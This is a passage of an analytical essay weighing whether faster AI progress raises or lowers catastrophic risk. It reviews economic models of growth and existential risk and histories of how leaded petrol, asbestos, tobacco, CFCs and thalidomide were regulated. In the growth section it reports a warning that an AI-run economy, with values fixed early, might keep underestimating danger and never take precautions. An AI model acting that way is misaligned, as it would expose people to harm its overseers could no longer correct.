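Work that AI doesn't speed up could limit how much faster safety research gets overall. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that half of safety research has a clear score and AI does it twenty times faster, while the other half still moves at human speed. The research would then take 52.5% as long as before (0.5/20 + 0.5), making it about 1.9 times as fast. That is slightly less than the doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement that METR inferred. Even if AI did all the scored work instantly,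 safety research would be only twice as fast.

### Growing rich enough to be careful

Progress might also help by making societies richer. Poor countries often tolerate filthy air while they industrialise and clean it up once they can afford to. Economists call this pattern, in which a harm rises and then falls as income grows, a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that the risk of human extinction could follow the same path. Humanity would now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for much safety.

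Leopold Aschenbrenner later revised the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The paper starts with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, the probability that humanity survives is e^(−X).

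In the simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, after which it is safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 4.9%. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping within the dangerous stage also leads to catastrophe eventually, because the yearly risk never ends.

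The next model adds a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of pandemics. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

- consumption: C = A·x
- hazard rate: δ = k·A^α·x^β, where k is a constant, 0 < α < β and β > 1

Better technology raises the hazard, and a smaller x lowers it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner therefore accepts the danger at first and sets x at 1. Later, she lowers x, sacrificing more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. It falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours a γ above 1.

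In their worked example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%, and jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points because people skip ten years of danger. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, so people eventually devote nearly all of their potential consumption to safety. If that is implausible, the rest of the hazard's projected path is doubtful too.

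Faster growth helps less if the danger lies in introducing new technologies rather than in having them. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to introduce a given set of inventions, so their total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk whenever it arrives, so speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, perhaps because careful testing takes time, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. A planner who responds well can reduce or even reverse this effect.

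Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and only the dangerous technology speeds up. Total risk goes from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival falls to zero. The favourable result requires either that everything relevant to risk accelerates together or that policy responds well to the danger.

Their critics doubt both conditions. Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports his objection that the 2020 model tied risk to consumption, though the worst dangers come from technology. The later model ties risk to technology instead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers the objection. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the work, pointed out that countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear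 their rivals, and that wealth does not remove that fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that an economy run by AI might never take the precautions. If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the risk, the AI could keep underestimating the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner insist that they are not arguing against regulation, since progress reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also concede that bad policy could overturn the result. Their 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* is somewhat more cautious about speed. It concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, but that above that rate society has to choose between consumption and safety.

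### Waiting to find out

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as mass disinformation or cyberattacks, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

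Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. In one numerical example, the initial probability that it is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A careful planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and adds the others as her confidence grows.

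It can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Suppose that the old technology improves by 2% a year, that a disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output, and that half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

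Faster improvement can justify slower adoption for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, so rapid improvement makes being unable to abandon it more harmful. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future so much richer that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. But in sectors where the losses from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

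Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this. Using the example's numbers, suppose a disaster in one sector would cost society four times the sector's output and cost the company itself twice its output. The right initial tax would be about 71% of output for the slower-improving technology and five times output, effectively a ban, for the faster one. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can temporarily bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm.

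The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations and shouldn't guide policy directly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, some early trials would be worth the risk. The model also fails if the technology improves faster than the rate at which people discount the future (4% a year in the example), so it cannot describe a century's progress in a decade.

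### Which model fits AI better?

The main difference between the two models is whether waiting is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman give society an old technology that carries no risk, so waiting only reduces output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start in a world that is already dangerous, so every year of waiting adds risk. Protection in Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes from learning, which happens as time passes even if society hardly uses the technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it comes from wealth and further invention, so slowing these down postpones it.

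An example with invented numbers shows how delaying AGI could either reduce or increase the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose AGI would bring a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrived today, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose too that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year, and that AGI would end them if it went well. The first year of delay then lowers the risk from AGI by one percentage point and adds 0.1 points from the other dangers. Delay keeps reducing the total risk for about 22 years. But if a year of preparation removed only 0.5% of the remaining risk, even the first year of delay would increase the total risk.

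For decisions about AI itself, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are closer to the truth. AI is advancing faster than other technologies, which is closer to the case in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find acceleration disastrous than to balanced progress. Much of the danger comes from releasing new systems that nobody fully understands. The benefits of wealth also come slowly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard keeps rising for 25 years, while some forecasters expect AI that can automate research in 2027. The policy response is also unlikely to be the best one while developers compete and bear only a fraction of the harm they might cause.

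Their model is more persuasive as a case against stopping technology in general. A world that froze all research would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, but it would go without better vaccines. The model also supports accelerating protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones, which Acemoglu and Lensman could accept. Even a pause in frontier AI would hold back some safety research, since Chen and colleagues needed a powerful model for theirs. But companies could keep using existing models for safety work during a pause.

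Acemoglu and Lensman are probably too optimistic about how companies would respond to a disaster. In most of their analysis, they assume that companies bear enough of the damage to abandon the technology wherever they still can. They note that if companies bear a small enough share, the technology remains profitable, and some will keep using it even after everyone knows the damage it causes.

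## Why were leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes sold for decades after their harms were known?

If society mismanages technology mainly because technology changes too fast, it should manage technologies that change slowly fairly well. Leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes are a useful test because each changed little for most of a century, and governments had decades to act on the first warnings.

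How long leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes were sold after their harms were known depends on whether "known" refers to suspicion, scientific evidence or public acceptance. Suspicion begins when a competent observer has good reason to worry. Scientific evidence means studies strong enough to convince most specialists who have no stake in the product. Public acceptance, which may come much later, means that most ordinary people believe the harm is real.

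Two of the three histories come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a pair of case collections published in 2001 and 2013. The agency mostly chose cases in which nobody acted on an early warning, so the cases are not a representative sample.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel, which had been holding back more powerful engines. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors about the danger. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that General Motors' chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, had no experimental data but was confident that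 the average street would be almost free of lead.

The first people to die were factory workers. In October 1924 a man at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and was dead within days. Four of his colleagues soon died, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers died at two other plants. Staff at one of these called it "the house of butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated insects.

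At a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925, industry representatives blamed the deaths on careless workers and said the public faced no risk. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson disagreed. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted a month earlier that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

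The conference lasted less than seven hours. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to make the additive, suspended sales while a government committee investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research.

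Alcohol was available as an alternative to lead from the start. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and praised the fuel. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. American military tests in 1933 found that a 20% alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the results. Alcohol cost more. Midgley put the price of fuel from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, and a blend sold in the 1930s cost dealers an extra penny to handle.

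The leaded petrol industry financed the laboratory of its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe. He compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same factory, and later tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. He found lead in all of them and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless, but his comparison groups were contaminated too. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while measuring the age of the Earth, argued in 1965 that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson said Ethyl's representatives tried to buy his support with research money. He refused, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

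Leaded petrol was phased out partly to protect children's health and partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit these converters to meet a new air pollution law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that someone would invent a lead-tolerant converter, so in 1973 it also ordered a phased reduction in lead on health grounds. The makers of lead additives sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976.

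The EPA regulated lead in petrol before the science was settled. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recalls that evidence of harm at low doses was still weak, and that some public health specialists feared the rule would distract from lead paint. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and his colleagues provided stronger evidence. They had collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower IQs. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* treats this as the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure lowers intelligence.

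Needleman was a party to the dispute, and the industry attacked his character, so his account deserves some caution. But the results of removing lead from petrol are hard to dispute. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000, though removing lead from food cans and paint also helped. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites surveys which found that virtually every young American child in the late 1970s had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, above the 3.5 at which American health officials now intervene.

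The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. Many poorer countries took much longer, and 117 countries were still using it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the last service stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. This ended its use in road vehicles, but small aircraft still emit lead, as *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* discusses.

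*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans had lost 824 million IQ points to lead by 2015, an average of about 2.6 each. The estimate covers lead from every source, but petrol was a major one. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths worldwide, but UNEP cites an estimate that banning leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Even a tenth of that rate over fifty years would come to six million deaths.

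### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. The first large mine opened in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years companies had put asbestos into more than a hundred products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its sharp, glass-like dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a dying man of 33 who said that the nine people he had first worked with in one room were all dead. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, Murray told a government inquiry about the man in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody checked on the nine deaths.

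Insurers, who stood to lose money, took the danger more seriously. By 1918 some in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British officials had scientific evidence by 1930, when two government inspectors reported on 363 workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job. These figures were probably underestimates, because the inspectors had examined only people still well enough to work.

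Evidence that asbestos caused cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, and some had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure appeared to be enough, though the cancer took about forty years to develop.

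Smoking made the danger of asbestos harder to measure. A later study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten. If the extra risks simply added up, an asbestos worker who smoked would have had about fourteen times the normal risk (1 + 4 + 9). The actual figure was over fifty because each made the other more dangerous. An asbestos company could therefore blame many of the deaths on cigarettes.

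Some American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s, and by the 1970s substitutes existed for most purposes. But cartels of asbestos producers obstructed them, and asbestos was cheap because its price left out the cost of the illness it caused. It also had benefits, such as fireproofing theatres and improving brakes. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, called it ludicrous to ban a material that could save more lives than it endangered, but that judgement relied on a gross underestimate of the deaths asbestos caused.

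Turner Brothers, the company that had asked Doll to study its workers, tried to suppress his findings. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and officials had prosecuted only two offenders by 1968. A new dust limit in 1969 did not take cancer into account. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers exposed at that limit would still develop asbestosis.

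In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working in an asbestos factory for a few months. The British government responded with stricter exposure limits and, in 1984, a licensing system. In 1998 it decided to ban asbestos altogether, and the European Union followed, giving its members until 2005 to comply. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French and European bans at the World Trade Organization and lost. The United States did not ban the only type it still imported until 2024, and Russia, China and India still use asbestos.

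Gee and Greenberg cite projections that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the 35 years from about 2000. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965, after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of in 1993.

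### Cigarettes

Lung cancer was so rare in 1900 that medical journals had described only about 140 cases. In 1912 Isaac Adler, who wrote the first book on the disease, named tobacco as a possible cause but thought it too early to judge. Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* describes how the evidence grew. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 lung cancer patients with a similar number of people without cancer and found the patients were far more likely to have smoked. Five more studies of this kind appeared in 1950, including one by Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain.

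Critics could still object that people with lung cancer might remember their smoking differently from healthy people. To rule this out, researchers recorded the smoking habits of healthy people and then tracked who died. By 1954 Doll and Hill had found that people who smoked at least 35 cigarettes a day were about forty times as likely to die of lung cancer as non-smokers. Laboratory work supported the link, since painting smoke tar on mice gave them tumours, and chemists found carcinogens in the smoke.

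Quitting smoking costs nothing but is very difficult for an addict. Nicotine gum, an alternative that supplies the drug without the smoke, did not go on sale until the late 1970s.

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to studies linking smoking to cancer. They decided to call for more research and present the question as unsettled. But when three scientists from British American Tobacco consulted dozens of American experts in 1958, all but one of the experts believed that researchers had proved the link. In the early 1960s a chemist at R. J. Reynolds privately called the evidence for it "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant".

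British companies relied less on publicity. Berridge (2006) points out in *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* that they had closer relations with the government, and tobacco was financially important to the country.

Doubt that smoking causes lung cancer lasted a long time, even among doctors. In 1954 only 41% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that smoking was a cause of the disease. In 1960 only a third of American doctors considered it a major cause, and nearly half of doctors smoked at least occasionally. In 1972 the tobacco industry made a film questioning the dangers of smoking. The industry's tests showed that the film cut the share of viewers who believed that cigarettes cause lung cancer from 75% to 57%.

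In 1964 the US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in men. Warning labels and a ban on broadcast advertising followed over the next seven years. Consumption per person began to fall in 1964, but the population was growing, and total American cigarette sales did not peak until 1982.

The closest thing to a worldwide measure against smoking is the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003 and in force since 2005. More than 180 parties have promised steps such as large health warnings, higher taxes and restrictions on advertising, but the treaty doesn't ban cigarettes. The United States signed it but never ratified it. China's cigarette consumption more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2010.

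By a common estimate, tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Proctor, who has testified against the industry in court, calculates that cigarettes cause roughly one death for every million smoked, after a delay of about 25 years. At that rate, the six trillion smoked in 1990 killed about six million people in 2015. He also estimates that millions of lives would have been saved if American smoking had begun to decline in 1954 instead of 1964.

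### How long action took

The table gives the year in which the harm became known in each sense, with the response lag from that year in brackets.

| Product and country | Suspicion | Scientific evidence | Public acceptance | First effective measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 (54 years) | 1979 (3 years after the measure) | No good record | 1976, when the EPA's rule survived in court |
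| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 (86 years) | 1930 for asbestosis (54 years); 1964 for mesothelioma (20 years) | About 1982 (2 years) | 1984, stricter limits and licensing |
| Cigarettes, United States | 1912 (52 years) | 1950 (14 years) | Between 1954 and 1973 (no clear lag) | 1964, the Surgeon General's report |

Some of these dates are debatable. If the 1969 dust limit was effective, each asbestos lag is fifteen years shorter. Counting only a fall in total cigarette sales would add eighteen years to the tobacco lags. Acceptance is the hardest to date, and a single documentary is only a rough marker of it.

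Governments took at least half a century to act on each product after harm was first suspected. It would be unfair to call all of that delay negligence, because many early suspicions turn out to be wrong and no government can act on every one. The longest delay after good scientific evidence appeared was 54 years, and in at least one case governments acted before such evidence existed. Rob De Jong, a UNEP official, said in 2021 that leaded petrol was a mistake from the start even if people "may not have known it at the time". His claim about what people knew is wrong if good reason for suspicion counts as knowing, but defensible if knowing requires proof that ordinary exposure harmed children.

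Tobacco companies have exploited this ambiguity in court. An article on the History News Network describes their combined defence of "common knowledge" and "open controversy". They argued that smokers knew the danger and had only themselves to blame, but also that nobody had proved the danger, so the companies were right to deny it.

Effective measures tended to come at about the time the public accepted the danger, probably in part because of public pressure. In 1983, within half an hour of receiving a royal commission's recommendation, the British government agreed to seek lead-free petrol. There had been a vigorous public campaign, and an election was approaching. But official action can also change public opinion, as the Surgeon General's report on smoking probably did.

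### Why governments and companies waited

In each case a few companies made large profits, while the harm fell, often decades later, on many people who mostly did not know one another. Proctor estimates that a manufacturer earns about a cent on each cigarette. At one death per million cigarettes, that is a profit of about $10,000 for each customer killed. The manufacturer had a strong financial reason to fight regulation, but a smoker in 1955 could not know whether he would be among the victims.

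Delay protects a company even if it must eventually pay for the damage. A company that discounts future costs at a rate r a year values a payment H, due in t years, at

H / (1 + r)^t

Mesothelioma typically appears forty years after exposure to asbestos. At a discount rate of 10%, a million dollars of compensation due in forty years is worth only about $22,000 today. If the company also expects nine in ten victims never to win a claim, the figure falls to $2,200. Turner Brothers' asbestos profits peaked in 1965 at almost £9 million. In 1994 it set aside up to £1 billion for claims, long after its earlier shareholders had collected their dividends.

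Delayed harm is also hard to prove. At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, one health official argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. That was long enough to detect sudden deaths but not slow damage. By the time asbestos workers fell ill, factory managers could say that conditions had improved since those workers were exposed. Proving them wrong would take another twenty to forty years, and by then conditions would have changed again.

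This mattered so much because officials generally expected critics to prove that a product was dangerous, rather than manufacturers to prove that it was safe. In 1925 the president of Ethyl called leaded petrol an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst, the official who had cited the 27 months without poisonings, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Even he privately worried about lead, but he feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

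Waiting for proof is a poor rule when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of precaution. Suppose a safer product would cost society K more, and the existing one will do harm worth H if the critics are right. Switching is worthwhile whenever the probability p that they are right satisfies

p × H > K

If replacing a product costs an extra $1 billion and keeping it could cause $20 billion of harm, replacing it is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 5%. A regulator who insists on being 95% sure would leave the product on sale at any probability between 5% and 95%. The American appeals court that upheld the lead rule in 1976 was much closer to weighing the risk against the cost than to requiring near-certainty. It held that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm it is meant to prevent.

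Companies could also make harm harder to prove. They paid for research that emphasised uncertainty, and sometimes controlled what scientists published. When General Motors funded government experiments on leaded petrol, Ethyl demanded to approve the drafts and had the word "lead" replaced by "ethyl" even in internal letters. Companies also exaggerated the cost of regulation. In 1973 the EPA estimated that removing lead from petrol would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement put the figure at a million.

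Research alone might not have changed the companies' decisions. Needleman recalled a dinner at which a DuPont representative, after a good deal of wine, explained why the company had not developed a safer additive. Its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so the $100 million needed for research didn't seem worth spending. An anecdote from one side of a dispute isn't strong evidence, but it is consistent with the industry's long defence of lead after its own chemists had praised alcohol as an alternative.

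Finally, people and governments came to depend on the products, which made them harder to remove, much as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. Smokers were addicted. Builders had put asbestos into many walls and pipes, which are still dangerous to demolish. By the late 1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. Britain, one of the last industrialised countries to adopt unleaded petrol, had Europe's largest plant for making the lead additive. The European Environment Agency recommends relying on a wider range of technologies, so that no single product becomes as hard to replace as asbestos was.

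### Failure without speed

None of these causes requires a technology to change quickly. A cigarette in 1980 was much like one in 1950, and asbestos dust was the same substance throughout the years when inspectors were writing their rules. Lack of time cannot be the main reason Britain brought only two prosecutions over asbestos in 37 years, or American cigarette sales kept rising for decades after the studies of 1950. Doubting that society will control a profitable and harmful technology therefore doesn't depend on any view about how fast it will advance.

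Leaded petrol is a partial exception because it took over most of the American market in little more than a decade, and researchers would have needed much longer to measure slow damage to children. But the government had half a century to pay for the studies its own committee had requested in the 1920s, and it did not start until about 1970. Most of the people who could have funded the studies earlier did not want to know the results.

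These histories can make someone more pessimistic about control while weakening the link they see between fast progress and failure. The woman in the earlier example put the probability of fast progress at 60%, and the probability of failed control at 70% if progress was fast and 30% if it was slow. Suppose the three cases persuade her to raise that 30% to 60%. Her overall probability of failure rises from 54% to 66% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6). Learning for certain that progress will be fast would now raise it by only four percentage points, to 70%, instead of by sixteen.

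She should not shift her estimate that far on these three cases alone, because historians chose them for having gone badly. A fair estimate would also count the technologies that governments controlled in good time, such as the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

An optimist can also object that society did eventually reduce the harm. No country sells leaded petrol for cars any more, most rich countries have banned asbestos, and smoking has declined across much of the world. The companies had money, political allies and decades of practice at creating doubt, yet they lost many of the most important battles. This is good evidence that powerful industries don't always win. It also shows that a few determined people, such as Patterson and Needleman, can make a large difference.

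However, eventual success came too late for those who had already died, and it was partly due to luck. The United States removed lead from petrol partly because it damaged catalytic converters. Germany wanted the same converters to save its dying forests just as Britain was asking for lead-free petrol to protect its children. Nigel Haigh, who wrote about the episode for the European Environment Agency, calls it pure chance that the two concerns arose together, and wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

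The objection is much stronger against predictions of existential catastrophe than against predictions of serious harm. Society failed to prevent millions of deaths from these products, which is serious harm by any reasonable definition, but it survived and could learn from its mistakes. It eventually succeeded because the damage built up gradually and left most people able to respond. A response that takes fifty years can still work against a poison that harms each generation by a similar amount. It would be far less useful against a technology whose dangers doubled every year, so rapid progress could make society's slow response much more harmful, even though it did not cause that slowness.

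## Which dangerous technologies were brought under control, and does AI resemble them?

Governments and companies have sometimes acted much faster than they did on lead, asbestos and tobacco. Historians usually say that society succeeded in controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, the drug thalidomide, genetically engineered bacteria, cars and airliners, and partly succeeded with nuclear weapons.

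### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies once put into spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, only four years later. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. In 1985 British scientists described a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and amendments later required them to stop by 1996.

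The treaty also dealt with the collective action problem. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with nonmembers, so a country lost more by staying out than by joining. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money for new equipment. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its research into substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, but revived it in 1986. A company with a substitute to sell could profit from a ban, which helps explain why DuPont came to support one.

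Countries have now phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency (Infostart, *Fény az alagút végén*, 2026). The ozone hole in any one year is an unreliable measure of this success. WMO (2026) found that ozone loss in the hole peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A year later, unusual winds made the hole the largest in a decade, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). A better measure is how large the 2026 hole would have been if the air still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000. A leading NASA researcher estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger, or about 10 to 20%.

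Even this success is slow and incomplete. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives 2066 as the expected date for Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level, almost eighty years after the treaty. The gases that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that factories still using some CFCs as raw materials leak more than scientists expected.

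### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused malformed limbs and other serious damage in at least 10,000 babies. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug was the cause, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks.

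Most American children escaped harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept returning the drug's application as incomplete. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and each return restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug and made companies prove in controlled trials that their drugs worked. This reversed the burden of proof that had protected leaded petrol. The bill had stalled until newspapers reported Kelsey's story, so a disaster that happened mostly in other countries led to the American law.

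Strict drug laws can also lead to deaths. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that regulators err toward strictness because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something good.

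### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses would escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

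The response at Asilomar came before the technology had harmed anyone. The feared accidents never happened, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop when they are worried, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. The scientists gave up little by stopping, because few laboratories could do the work and no company was yet selling a product. The pause did not restrain people who wanted to do harm. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a biological weapons programme, which AI Impacts cites as the best example of a government doing in secret what almost everyone condemned.

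### Cars and airliners

American road deaths fell by 95% between 1921 and 2023, from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles to 1.26. The rate had already fallen by more than three quarters by 1966, when Congress first authorised national safety standards for cars, so much of the change must have come from better roads, trained drivers and other improvements. The risk of flying fell even more. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculate that an airline passenger's risk of death per flight fell by 97%, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators publish its causes, and every airline that flies the same aircraft can correct the fault.

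Pinker claims that death rates at work, at home and in transport have fallen by "more than 95 (and often 99) percent" from their peaks, citing his own book, *Enlightenment Now*. The book reports that over the century Americans became 96% less likely to die in a car accident, 99% less likely to die in a plane crash and 95% less likely to die at work. But death rates dropped by 92% for fires, 90% for drowning and only 59% for falls, so the claim is too strong for accidents at home. The book also notes that accidental poisoning, mostly by drugs, has become more common.

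The claim also depends on what the deaths are divided by. American road deaths per 100,000 people fell by 60%, from about 30 in 1937 to 12 in 2023. The fall per mile driven was larger, because people drive far more than they used to. Deaths at work fell by 94%, from about 61 per 100,000 workers in 1913 to 3.5 in 2023, though officials counted them differently in the two years.

None of this weakens Pinker's argument much, since a 90% fall is still a great achievement. The time it took is a bigger problem for him, because the death rate per mile halved roughly every 24 years and about four million Americans have died on the roads.

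### Nuclear weapons

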